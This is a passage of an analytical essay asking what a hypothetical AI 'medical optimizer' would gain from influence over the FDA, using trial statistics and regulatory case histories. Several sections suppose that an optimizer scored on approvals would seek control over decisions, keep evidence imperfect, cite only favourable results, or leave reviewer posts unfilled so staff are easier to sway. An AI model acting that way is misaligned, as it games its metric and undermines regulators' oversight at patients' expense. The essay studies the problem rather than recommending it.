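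Amodei puts most weight on better drugs. He argues that trials are slow largely because they test drugs that barely work, and notes that the mRNA vaccines for COVID were approved in nine months. Teslo objects that he conflates a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is osteoporosis. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, so tests on them predict unusually well which drugs will work, and 84 percent of phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58 percent across all diseases. But to show that a drug prevents fractures, a company typically has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

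For osteoporosis, then, influence over what counts as proof could be worth more than a better way of predicting which drugs work. For Alzheimer's disease, a medical optimizer would probably do better with laboratories, and enough computing power to interpret the results, than with influence. Amodei thinks the main obstacle there is that scientists don't know what causes the disease and need better tools to measure what goes wrong.

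### How influence differs from a machine

The table leaves out the chance that an attempt at influence fails. Suppose a campaign to change the trial rules costs the same as the computing power needed to eliminate the remaining half-year of discovery. The computing power is certain to save half a year, while the campaign saves two years only if it works, so the campaign is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 25 percent. Before AI sped up discovery, the computing power would have saved five years and been the better choice even if the campaign were certain to succeed.

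Influence can also be very slow. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have regulators accept bone density as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis drugs. By her account, the obstacles were institutional rather than scientific: different sponsors held the trial data, few funders wanted to pay for something everyone could use, and the regulatory process was long and opaque. Twelve years is longer than the remaining path of the drug in the example, so such an effort would have come too late to help it.

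Once regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, every sponsor working on the disease can use it. If it took two years off the trials of ten later drugs, it would save a total of 20 years of waiting. Better prediction software can also serve many drugs, so this benefit isn't unique to influence. Shorter trials might also bring more drugs into development. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent.

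An optimizer can add a computer with little risk of provoking anyone, but officials may become harder to sway if they notice someone trying. Competitors will also try to sway them, and if two optimizers each push their own drug towards the front of the same queue, much of their effort cancels out. They would both gain if they persuaded the government to hire more reviewers. Amodei warns that without reform, AI will "jam or overload" the regulatory system with new drugs. Again using invented numbers, an agency that can review 60 applications a year but receives 90 falls another half-year behind each year. As AI gets better at discovering drugs, it becomes more valuable to expand that agency or change how it works.

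Influence can make things worse for everyone else. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the US policy organisation EIG, cites research by Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Francesca Lotti, who found that market leaders are more likely to have political connections and less likely to innovate. This is a correlation, and it concerns companies in general, but it suggests that an optimizer built to maximise one drug company's revenue might gain by keeping a rival's better drug off the market. A medical optimizer whose goal was to cure patients, whoever sold the cure, would have a reason to resist that.

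Influence is also easy to lose. An election can remove a friendly official, and a scandal can end a regulator's trust in a week. Computers go out of date, but they keep working even if people lose trust in their owner. A new law or published standard usually lasts longer than one official's goodwill, so an optimizer with a long-term plan should prefer changing the rules to relying on that goodwill.

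Influence is sometimes worth having because it makes computing power more useful. Teslo points out that AI systems for drug development learn mostly from cells and animals, which are imperfect guides to human biology, and that better predictions will need much more data from early human trials. She wants the United States to adopt something like Australia's notification scheme for most of these trials. A medical optimizer with plenty of computers but too little human data might argue for the same reform, even if it had no particular drug to get approved.

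## What would influence over drug approval gain?

A medical optimizer that cares about patients gains from influence over a drug regulator such as the FDA only where the regulator would otherwise decide wrongly, decide late or demand unnecessary evidence. The value of that influence therefore depends on how often the regulator errs and whether it errs by being too strict or too lenient.

### What the FDA decides

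US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, meaning well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what the sponsor claims on the label. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for sponsors, explains that these studies must separate the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. Reviewers must also find that the benefits outweigh the risks, and a trial big enough to prove effectiveness may still be too small or too short to show whether they do.

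Because trials never remove all doubt, the FDA can make two kinds of error. It can approve a drug that does nothing or does more harm than good, or it can reject or delay a drug that works. The usual statistical threshold limits the first kind by counting a trial as a success only if a drug with no effect would produce such a good result at most 2.5 percent of the time. A stricter threshold would let through fewer useless drugs, but sponsors would need bigger trials or would miss more drugs that work. For severe diseases without good treatments, the FDA tolerates more uncertainty, partly because many patients have told officials that they would accept it in return for earlier access.

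### What caution costs

Before 1962, a company had to show the FDA only that a new drug was safe, and the agency had 180 days to refuse. Congress then required proof of effectiveness as well, removed the deadline and gave the agency control over clinical testing. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that companies introduced 41.5 drugs a year containing a compound nobody had sold before from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

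Peltzman tested whether the number of new drugs would have fallen without the 1962 law by fitting a model to the years before it. The model predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of compounds already on sale. It predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole drop to the law. He estimated that patients lost far more from the missing drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

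Fifteen years of data is little to base such a model on, but a comparison with Britain suggests the same conclusion. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, and about half as many from 1966 to 1971. More seriously, the paper doesn't cover the law's effects on drug safety, which are much of what the law's defenders value.

The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that the FDA has an incentive to be too cautious. Newspapers can name some of the victims when it approves a harmful drug, but when it holds back a good one, nobody can tell which of the people who died would have been saved. Tabarrok calls this the "invisible graveyard". Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, points out that many patients who are waiting for a drug turn to treatments outside the FDA's control, which may be unsafe or useless. He also finds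 that the fast approval of COVID vaccines in 2020 brought very large net benefits to both health and the economy.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving ineffective drugs against the harm of rejecting effective ones, using data on the death and disability that each disease causes. For pancreatic cancer, they found that the best threshold for the chance of approving an ineffective drug was 27.9 percent instead of the usual 2.5, since patients with so little time lose less by trying a useless drug than by missing a good one. For prostate cancer the best threshold was 1.2 percent, which makes the usual standard too lenient. An optimizer that cared about patients and accepted this method would ask for looser standards for some diseases and stricter ones for others, while one whose designers scored it on approvals would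 cite only the pancreatic cancer result, because it supports approving more drugs.

### What review prevents

Tabarrok adds that wrong approvals get corrected, because testing continues after a drug goes on sale, while wrong rejections almost never do. Both claims seem too strong. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* that hundreds of the studies the agency requires after approval are behind schedule. And Brown and colleagues measured the 829-day delay in drugs that the FDA first refused and later approved, so at least some rejected drugs eventually reach patients.

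The best evidence that review prevents harm comes from products that looked good until they were tested in a large trial. FDA's *22 Case Studies* (2017) describes 22 drugs, vaccines and devices with promising phase II results. Phase III did not confirm effectiveness in 14 cases, safety in one and both in seven. Two of the products increased the problem they were meant to prevent.

Bitopertin, a schizophrenia drug from Roche, reduced symptoms such as social withdrawal by 25 percent in a phase II trial of more than 320 patients. Three phase III trials then tracked over 1,800 patients for a year or more, and two of them found no significant benefit over placebo. Brivanib, a liver cancer drug, shrank or stabilised tumours in about half of patients before phase III. In phase III, patients on brivanib lived a median of 9.5 months, compared with 9.9 months for patients on the existing drug, and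 they tolerated brivanib less well. A regulator that accepted tumour response as proof might have approved it. The FDA chose these examples from a larger pool, so they don't show how often promising drugs fail in this way, but Norstella's success rates suggest such failures are common.

Thalidomide, which caused birth defects in Europe around 1960, is the most famous argument for strict review, but it is a weaker argument than its fame suggests. As Peltzman notes, the FDA kept the drug off the American market under the old law. According to a Cato Institute article (2024), the agency was still reviewing it when the harm came to light and would probably have approved it eventually. Even so, the slow review protected American families because it gave the reports from Europe time to arrive.

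Evidence that review sustains trust is more indirect. In the hearings that led to the 1962 law, a former medical director of a drug company told senators that firms sold many of their failures, and that by the time doctors learned what a company had known from the start, it had new products ready. Doctors who can't rely on a regulator have to find out which drugs work by prescribing them. Business groups seem to value this trust too. The US Chamber of Commerce wants faster drug development but opposes any weakening of the evidence standards, according to *How FDA Can Speed Drug Innovation Without Cutting Corners* (Delaney, 2026). Many of the companies it represents would save money under weaker standards, which makes its opposition more telling.

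### A hundred applications

Suppose a regulator receives 100 applications, 80 of them for drugs that work. It rejects 10 of those 80 and approves 5 of the 20 drugs that don't work. An optimizer could respond by taking control and approving everything. It could instead supply better evidence, which might persuade the regulator to accept the 10 good drugs it rejected, and might also reveal the 5 approved drugs that don't work.

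| | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator alone | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| Control, approving everything | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Better evidence for the 10 refused drugs | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Perfect evidence on every drug | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Control over approval would get 10 more good drugs approved along with 15 useless ones, while better evidence would add the same 10 without the 15. An AI scored on approvals would get 25 more approvals from control but only 5 more from perfect evidence, so it would have a strong reason to seek control and some reason to keep the evidence imperfect. An AI scored on patients cured would get the same 10 good drugs either way, but it would prefer better evidence because patients who take a useless drug may miss one that works.

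Control over approval could even leave patients worse off. It would raise the share of useless drugs among those approved from one in fifteen to one in five. If doctors noticed and prescribed new drugs an eighth less often, 80 good drugs would help patients no more than 70 had before.

A more careful optimizer would overturn only the refusals it thought mistaken. If it judged the 25 refused drugs correctly 80 percent of the time, it would get 8 good drugs approved and only 3 useless ones. That looks like a good trade, but the optimizer could instead show the reviewers the evidence behind its judgments. It would need more influence than that only if the reviewers couldn't follow the analysis, the rules barred them from counting it, or they insisted on a new trial while patients died. The last possibility is the hardest to dismiss, because the optimizer might be right about the drug.

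### What trials are for

The optimizer would also have to consider what it would lose by skipping that trial. Teslo distinguishes two functions of trials, validation and learning. Validation, the main purpose of phase III, is confirming that a drug works and is safe. Learning, the main purpose of the small early trials, is finding out how a drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds. Researchers can finish these early trials fairly quickly and build on them.

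Without validation, an optimizer that got all 100 drugs approved would not know which 20 failed. It could watch the patients who took them, but with no comparison group it would struggle to tell a drug's effect from the natural course of the disease.

The loss of learning would grow over time. Suppose the 20 failures all rest on the same mistaken theory of a disease. Without trial results to reveal this, the optimizer might repeat the mistake in its next hundred drugs. Roche developed bitopertin because people with schizophrenia have less of the chemical glycine in their blood and spinal fluid, and the drug made more of it available between nerve cells. Its failure in phase III cast doubt on that whole approach, which would be useful to know when designing the next drug. An optimizer with an open-ended goal of curing disease would therefore lose a great deal by overriding trials, while one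 with a single drug to deliver would lose less because it has no next drug to improve.

Some clinical trials produce almost no new information, and an optimizer could fairly ask the FDA to drop them. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi give the example of biosimilars, which are near copies of complex biological medicines. Chemists can now compare a biosimilar with the original so closely that a further trial in patients may add little. But the two authors think no algorithm's confidence can replace a trial for an Alzheimer's drug with an untested mechanism.

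### One decision or the rules for all of them

The easiest decisions to influence are the close ones. *Review highlights lack of consistency in FDA's 'close call' approvals* (Schneider, 2021) describes research on 22 borderline applications. In some of them, the FDA reversed a refusal after reinterpreting the evidence it already had. An optimizer with a persuasive reading of the same trial could sometimes get the same result. But the agency's drug centre sent only 19 letters of refusal in 2025, and many of those were presumably right, so even reversing every mistaken refusal would add only a handful of approvals a year.

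A change in the standard of evidence has a wider effect because it also influences which drugs companies develop. The 2015 cancer study that Teslo cites found that the FDA accepted short-term surrogate endpoints in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment. Most of the missing drugs in Peltzman's study probably never reached the FDA, so overturning its refusals would not have brought them to market.

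The FDA changed one such standard in 2026. For decades it had generally wanted two convincing trials, though since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one with confirmatory evidence. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would now be the default. Martin Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. They wrote that a trial of this kind costs between $30 million and $150 million and can take years.

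Requiring one trial instead of two makes it more likely that an ineffective drug will pass. A drug that does nothing passes one trial 250 times in 10,000, but passes two only about 6 times in 10,000, because both trials have to give a false positive. Prasad and Makary reply that companies now rarely test inert substances, and that knowledge of how a drug works can make up for the missing second trial.

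Whether they are right depends on how many of the tested drugs work. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter final trials, and each trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time. If only 100 work, one trial passes 90 of them and about 22 useless ones, so a fifth of the successes are false. A second trial removes nearly all the useless drugs but also loses 9 good ones. If 500 work, one trial passes 450 of them and about 12 useless ones. A second trial then does more harm than good, because it loses 45 good drugs to remove those 12. More than half of phase III programmes succeed, so the average drug is probably closer to the second case. The June draft guide addresses the first case by warning that the usual threshold may be too loose for a single trial when a drug's prospects are poor.

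One of the FDA's own case studies illustrates a risk of the new default. The agency had approved Qutenza, a skin patch containing the substance that makes chillies hot, for nerve pain after shingles. The company then tested it for nerve pain caused by HIV in two similar trials. The first found significant relief and the second did not, and in 2012 the FDA's advisers judged the evidence insufficient. Under the 2026 draft, earlier trials in a closely related condition can count as strong confirmatory evidence, so the first HIV trial might have been enough without the second. However, the second trial may have missed a real benefit.

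The change is smaller in practice than it sounds. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, finds that the most common number of studies behind an approval has been one since 2017. According to AJMC, the new default will mostly affect drugs for common diseases, because the FDA already often approved cancer and rare-disease drugs on a single trial. The agency has also loosened other requirements. Under a February draft on treatments tailored to individual patients, evidence that a treatment corrects the known genetic cause of a disease can make up for very small numbers of patients (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026).

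Some of the time savings did not require weaker evidence. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) explains that companies had been submitting more manufacturing data than they needed before a first human trial. The agency clarified its requirements on a web page and estimates that this can save companies 6 to 12 months, about as long as a whole review takes. An optimizer could find and report misunderstandings like this one without pressuring anyone.

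The history of the one-trial policy suggests that persuading a few senior people can be enough to change a standard. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials criticised how the agency had developed and announced the policy. According to BioSpace's *It's Official*, the dispute drove out at least one senior official. Makary resigned within months, but the policy outlasted him. The agency published the draft guidance in June and, according to Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), took comments until 22 September.

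### An agency short of staff

An optimizer could also try to increase the FDA's capacity. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in November that the agency was still recovering from layoffs and early retirements in 2025, and that a lawyer who advises companies doubted it would solve the staff shortage soon. The agency also lacks a permanent leader. The White House withdrew its nominee in November, and at the end of that month the health secretary named Sara Brenner acting commissioner. Some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent commissioner until President Trump's term ends, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026).

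More reviewers could reduce both errors at once, because with more time for each application they could recover some of the 10 good drugs in the example and catch some of the 5 useless ones. An optimizer could argue for this in public, since rivals would gain too. But persuading the FDA would not be enough, because money and appointments depend on Congress and the White House.

An optimizer scored on approvals might do better if reviewer jobs stayed empty. Reviewers who are short of time probably rely more on the sponsor's own analysis and on whatever AI tools their agency gives them, which makes them easier to sway.

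### When drugs arrive faster

Epstein and Niazi, like Amodei, expect AI to send the FDA many more drug candidates. They also expect sponsors to push for smaller trials or none. They argue that faster discovery does not justify accepting weaker evidence, because a prediction that a drug will work is not proof that it helps patients. They want the agency to state which uncertainty each requirement is meant to resolve. Regulators should then, in their view, accept a validated model or a small study if it can resolve that uncertainty, and insist on a randomised trial if nothing else can. They also want reviewers to see a model's training data, its assumptions and the ways it fails.

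If AI brought ten times as many drugs to final trials and still only one in ten worked, a single trial of each would pass about 225 useless drugs instead of 22. Faster discovery would then be a reason to require stronger evidence. If AI instead raised the share of drugs that work from one in ten to one in two, a positive result from the same trial would be much more reliable, and an optimizer could honestly ask for less proof. It would first have to show that its drugs succeed more often in patients, but AI-enabled programmes have so far done no better than their peers in phase II.

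## What has human pressure on drug regulators achieved?

Companies, patients and politicians have tried for decades to sway the FDA. Their record is the nearest thing to an experiment on what a medical optimizer would gain from influence. The evidence is rough because people write more about the campaigns that succeeded.

### Why a regulator might give way

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. A favourable rule is worth a lot to each of a few firms, while its cost is spread over millions of customers who barely notice it. The firms therefore have more reason than the customers do to organise and to offer politicians votes and money. The result, a regulator that serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense, is usually called regulatory capture.

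In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that FDA officials guard the agency's reputation with several audiences, including doctors, scientists, Congress, patients and drug companies. They are cautious because a bad approval is public and hard to take back. They give way when refusing a drug looks worse for the agency than approving it, and patients can create that pressure as well as companies can.

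The two accounts are hard to distinguish using approval statistics alone. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) used a mathematical model to show that an honest regulator could still favour large, established firms, because it knows more about companies whose drugs it has judged before.

### AIDS activists

In the late 1980s, people with AIDS were dying while possible treatments were still in trials. The protest group ACT UP wanted the FDA to release these treatments sooner. In October 1988, more than a thousand demonstrators surrounded the agency's headquarters, and within two weeks the FDA announced rules that could let drugs for life-threatening diseases reach approval after phase II. The protesters don't deserve all the credit, since a White House task force on deregulation had already asked for such rules in August.

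Much of the activists' later influence came from expertise. The sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996) how they taught themselves virology and trial design, argued with researchers as near equals and won seats on the committees that planned government-funded AIDS trials. They pressed for entry criteria that fitted real patients, and for a "parallel track" to give experimental drugs to people who couldn't join a trial. More than 20,000 people received the drug ddI outside trials before the FDA approved it in 1991. The FDA based that approval largely on counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, and in 1992 it created a formal route for approving drugs on such surrogate endpoints.

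At first patients gained less than the activists had hoped. In the Concorde trial of 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms, starting the drug AZT early raised CD4 counts but did not help patients live longer. Such results made some activists wary of fast approval. In 1994, the Treatment Action Group, an offshoot of ACT UP, angered other activists by urging the FDA not to approve a new drug, saquinavir, until a large trial had tested it.

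Much better drugs then arrived. The FDA approved one of them, indinavir, in 42 days in 1996, and American AIDS deaths fell by almost half the following year. The strength of the new drugs explains most of that fall, but faster approval got them to patients sooner.

### Fees that paid for reviewers

The drug industry's most lasting gain came from paying for the regulator's staff. Under a 1992 law, companies have paid the agency fees in return for review deadlines. The fees let the agency hire about 600 more people in the first five years, and reviews became much faster.

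*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimates that faster access under this law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. As an extreme upper bound, it estimates that 56,000 years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. The exact figures for years saved deserve little trust because they depend on converting money into health, but even the lowest is more than twice the upper bound for years lost.

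The deadlines seem to have caused some of that harm. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of a later safety withdrawal. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the margin of error was very wide, and FDA staff disputed the data. Carpenter and other colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2012. If these findings are right, the pressure to finish on time sometimes hurt patients, even though the extra reviewers helped them.

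Stigler would point out that the industry also gained a regular say in how the agency works. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies it regulates. Patients seem to have benefited from this influence anyway.

### Vouchers for faster review

In June 2025, the FDA announced national priority vouchers, promising reviews in one to two months. Each voucher moves one product to the front of the queue but doesn't pay for any reviewers. The FDA named nine recipients in the first round and six more in the second.

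*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) gives the latest count, from a Reuters investigation in November. The agency had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the products, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. The 12 include the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss and the first pill of its kind for lowering cholesterol. But the total overstates the vouchers' effect, because one of the 12, the pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib, was approved about as fast as breakthrough cancer drugs typically were under the FDA's older procedures.

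The main dispute was over who got the vouchers. When the FDA announced the second round, it said a product could qualify by meeting a medical need, or if its maker agreed to lower prices or move manufacturing to the United States. Critics suspected that companies which met President Trump's demands on price got preferential treatment. A price cut is a poor basis for deciding which drug needs reviewing first, although patients may not have been worse off, since lower prices can help them as much as a faster review does. Xtalks reported criticism that the programme had no transparent criteria, and RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* describes how even trade associations asked the agency to be more open about it.

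Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one- to two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. The rules did give staff some protection, because the approval standards stayed the same and the usual FDA centre kept the final decision.

The programme depended heavily on Makary, the commissioner who had launched it. The agency has issued no new vouchers since he left in May 2026. Reuters' sources said that it had shelved the programme, though the health department says the programme is continuing. Career scientists have taken back control of the timelines for the nine drugs still in it. By contrast, the 1992 fees, which Congress wrote into law, have continued under every commissioner since.

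### Two approvals against expert advice

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lose their muscles because their cells make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres. Sarepta, an American company, applied for approval of its drug eteplirsen based mainly on a trial of only 12 boys. At a public hearing in April 2016, more than 50 people spoke, many of them patients and parents who were sure the drug worked. The FDA's outside advisers voted 7 to 6 that the evidence didn't support accelerated approval.

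The FDA's reviewers also opposed approval. In 12 boys from a later study, dystrophin had risen from 0.16 to 0.44 percent of the healthy level, which the reviewers thought was too little to predict a benefit. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled them in July 2016. Ellis Unger, a senior official, appealed and wrote that Woodcock had argued in discussions that the company needed capital. In September the commissioner let her decision stand, and the FDA approved the drug.

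The FDA followed this precedent between 2019 and 2021, when it approved three more drugs of the same type because they too raised dystrophin. Confirmatory trials of all three, reported in 2024 and 2025, missed their main goals. These results weaken the case for the surrogate endpoint behind all four approvals, but they don't prove that eteplirsen fails, since it works on a different group of mutations. Sarepta meanwhile earned hundreds of millions of dollars a year from eteplirsen. Some private insurers resisted covering it at first, but Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, generally has to cover approved drugs whose makers take part in its rebate scheme.

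Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab met much more resistance after approval. Biogen had stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed certain to fail. It then reanalysed the data and found that patients on the high dose had declined 22 percent more slowly in one trial, but not in the other. The company worked unusually closely with FDA staff on its application, and a congressional investigation later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and exchanges in one year. The Alzheimer's Association, the largest American patient group for the disease, campaigned for approval. When the FDA asked its advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The agency approved it anyway in June 2021, on the grounds that it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Three of the advisers resigned.

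Biogen set a price of $56,000 a year. Several leading hospitals refused to give the drug. In trials, the high dose caused swelling or small bleeds in the brains of about four in ten patients, mostly without symptoms. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for the drug only within randomised trials. Biogen's revenue from it in 2021 was about $3 million, equal to roughly 54 patient-years of treatment at the list price, for a disease that affects millions. The company abandoned the drug in January 2024.

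The approval also cost people who never took the drug. Medicare raised its monthly premium by $21.60 for 2022, and officials attributed about half of the increase to money set aside in case Medicare had to cover aducanumab.

Lecanemab, a drug with a similar target, won Medicare coverage more slowly, after a trial showed that it worked. In that trial of 1,795 people, it slowed decline by 27 percent, a modest effect that some doctors doubt patients would notice. The FDA's advisers unanimously agreed that the trial confirmed a benefit, the agency gave the drug full approval in 2023, and Medicare agreed to cover it for patients whose doctors enter them in a registry. An optimizer that wanted patients to receive aducanumab would have achieved almost nothing by controlling the FDA, because Medicare wanted evidence that the FDA had not required.

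Payers are an unreliable check on approvals forced by pressure, as eteplirsen's sales show. Medicare could refuse to cover aducanumab because the law lets it cover only what is reasonable and necessary. Medicaid has much less freedom, so such an approval can commit it to years of payments.

Across these cases, influence that added reviewers or improved the evidence helped patients more than influence that overrode reviewers. Part of the difference comes from the drugs themselves, because a drug with a large, obvious effect doesn't need an override, so overrides tend to involve doubtful drugs. The AIDS campaign doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it improved trials but also made the FDA accept weaker evidence. The campaign would probably look much worse today if the drugs of 1996 had failed.

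### Replimune, uniQure and the commissioner's exit

The dispute over Replimune's melanoma treatment, RP1, centred on how to count the trial's results. RP1 is a modified herpes virus that doctors inject into tumours, and patients in the trial received it with an existing immunotherapy. All 140 patients had cancer that had progressed on that kind of immunotherapy, and the trial had no comparison group. Doherty (2026), in *How RP1 Plus Nivolumab Overcame Two CRLs to Win Approval in Melanoma*, gives both sides' figures. Replimune reported that tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in 33.6 percent of patients, compared with the 5 to 7 percent it would expect from more immunotherapy alone.

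FDA scientists objected that shrinkage in an injected tumour might not reflect an effect on the cancer as a whole, and that biopsies and surgery could have inflated the results. They set aside patients whose measured tumours had all been injected, or who had no measurable tumours. Of the 89 patients who remained, 22 had responded, compared with 47 responders on the company's count. Those 22 were 24.7 percent of the remaining patients and 15.7 percent of the full group. Even 15.7 percent is well above the historical rate of 5 to 7 percent, but patients in a small trial can differ from those behind the historical figure.

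The FDA rejected Replimune's melanoma drug RP1 in July 2025 and again in April 2026. At a public hearing during the third review, outside advisers voted 10 to 3 that the results were interpretable and meaningful. A week later, on 6 August, the FDA granted accelerated approval. Gardner (2026), in *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*, credits physicians, patients and the advisers with persuading the agency to reconsider. A trial that could settle whether they were right should report in late 2027.

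uniQure's case is less advanced. Its gene therapy for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, requires brain surgery, and surgeons gave it to 29 people in the first two groups of its early studies. The company compared treated patients after three years with similar people from a registry, because only ten patients had received sham surgery and four of them later crossed over to the treatment, according to uniQure (2026). The FDA had objected to this evidence, then changed its mind after the commissioner left. Boggs, in *Flexibility restored?*, calls the decision to accept the three-year data for a filing another about-face.

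The company applied in September. Its four-year results then missed their primary endpoint, according to Nexithon Technologies' *uniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy Reaches the FDA on a Missed Endpoint* (2026). The FDA nonetheless accepted the application for review in November, with a decision due by 1 May 2027. Acceptance means only that the review can begin, as HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* points out. uniQure is also preparing a confirmatory trial with about 200 participants.

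Makary's departure as FDA commissioner is hard to credit to drug companies alone, because they were only some of his opponents. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump FDA chief is leaving after angering pharma CEOs* (2026) also lists vaping lobbyists and anti-abortion activists. According to *Makary's Exit Raises New Questions About FDA Stability And Direction* (Anderson, 2026), the last straw was reportedly his opposition to fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes. Investors still seem to have expected drug companies to benefit. BioSpace reported that uniQure's shares rose 23 percent over five days as he was leaving, and Replimune's nearly 29 percent.

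NTD's *FDA Commissioner Marty Makary Resigns* reports that Makary has defended the drug rejections as following the evidence. Raw Story's *Ex-Trump health official breaks from admin to go public with corruption claims* (2026) describes a November interview in which he accused the White House of caving in to industry lobbyists. He has an obvious interest in that version of events.

Carpenter's theory explains the RP1 reversal at least as well as regulatory capture does. After the hearing, the FDA could no longer claim that its refusal simply followed the science, because ten independent experts had publicly disagreed with it. Capture is worse at explaining why the agency rejected the drug twice and why its leader fell out with so many companies.

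The politics above the agency are even harder to influence. Heidi Overton, the White House's choice to succeed Makary, lost Senate support over vaccines, abortion drugs and flavoured vapes, according to *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (Gardner, 2026). An optimizer that had spent years winning over a commissioner or nominee could lose that influence because of a dispute over e-cigarettes.

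### Measured returns

The clearest measurements come from the votes of the FDA's outside advisers. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Genevieve Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined votes by nearly 1,400 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members without financial ties, those with ties only to the drug's sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in the sponsor's favor, and those who sat on advisory boards only for that sponsor had almost five times the odds. If an adviser without ties had a 60 percent chance of voting yes, the chance would be about 69 percent for the first group and 88 percent for the second. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no such bias.

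Money may not have changed anyone's mind, since companies probably invite experts who already like their drugs. Changing a few votes also may not change the result. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that excluding members with conflicts of interest would have made the votes less favourable to the drugs, but would not have reversed any majority.

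Patient groups also appear to influence drug approval. *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (Carpenter, 2002) analysed 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. Approval came faster when the disease had a richer patient organisation or more media coverage. The comparison can't fully separate pressure from need, because a disease may attract money and attention for the same reasons that make officials hurry. Companies pay for some of this advocacy. *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (Matthew McCoy and colleagues, 2017) found that at least 83 percent of 104 large American patient groups took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, but did not test whether that funding led to approvals.

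The most striking estimate of the return on lobbying comes from tax law. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) studied a 2004 tax break on American companies' foreign profits, which greatly benefited drug makers. They calculated that firms saved $220 for every dollar they spent lobbying for it. This figure makes lobbying look much more profitable than it usually is, because the researchers picked a campaign that had succeeded. Karam Kang (2016) included unsuccessful lobbying in a study of energy policy and found that lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy passed, but still returned more than 130 percent on average because the policies were worth so much.

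The same arithmetic would apply to drug approval. To use invented numbers, if a $1 million campaign raised the chance of an approval worth $500 million to a company by one percentage point, the expected gain would be $5 million. The company would gain from approval whether or not the drug worked, provided payers covered it, while patients would benefit only if the drug worked.

Drug and health-product companies spent just under $400 million on federal lobbying in 2024, according to the campaign-finance group OpenSecrets. That is about 0.4 percent of the roughly $100 billion that members of the industry's main American trade association spend on research each year, and much of the lobbying concerns prices and patents, not approvals. If another dollar of lobbying still returned $220, companies would surely spend far more. More likely, the returns fall quickly once a company has been heard,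 and it next needs a better trial result.

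## Would influence supply more patients for trials?

A company that needs a better trial result first needs patients, and most trials struggle to find them. *You Want To Join a Clinical Trial* (Andrews, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 86 percent of trials don't reach their recruitment targets on time. Most of these just run late, but of 2,579 trials that closed in 2011, 19 percent had either stopped for lack of patients or finished with less than 85 percent of the planned number (Carlisle et al., 2015). About 48,000 people had accepted the risks of joining the trials that fell short, which often produced no useful answer.

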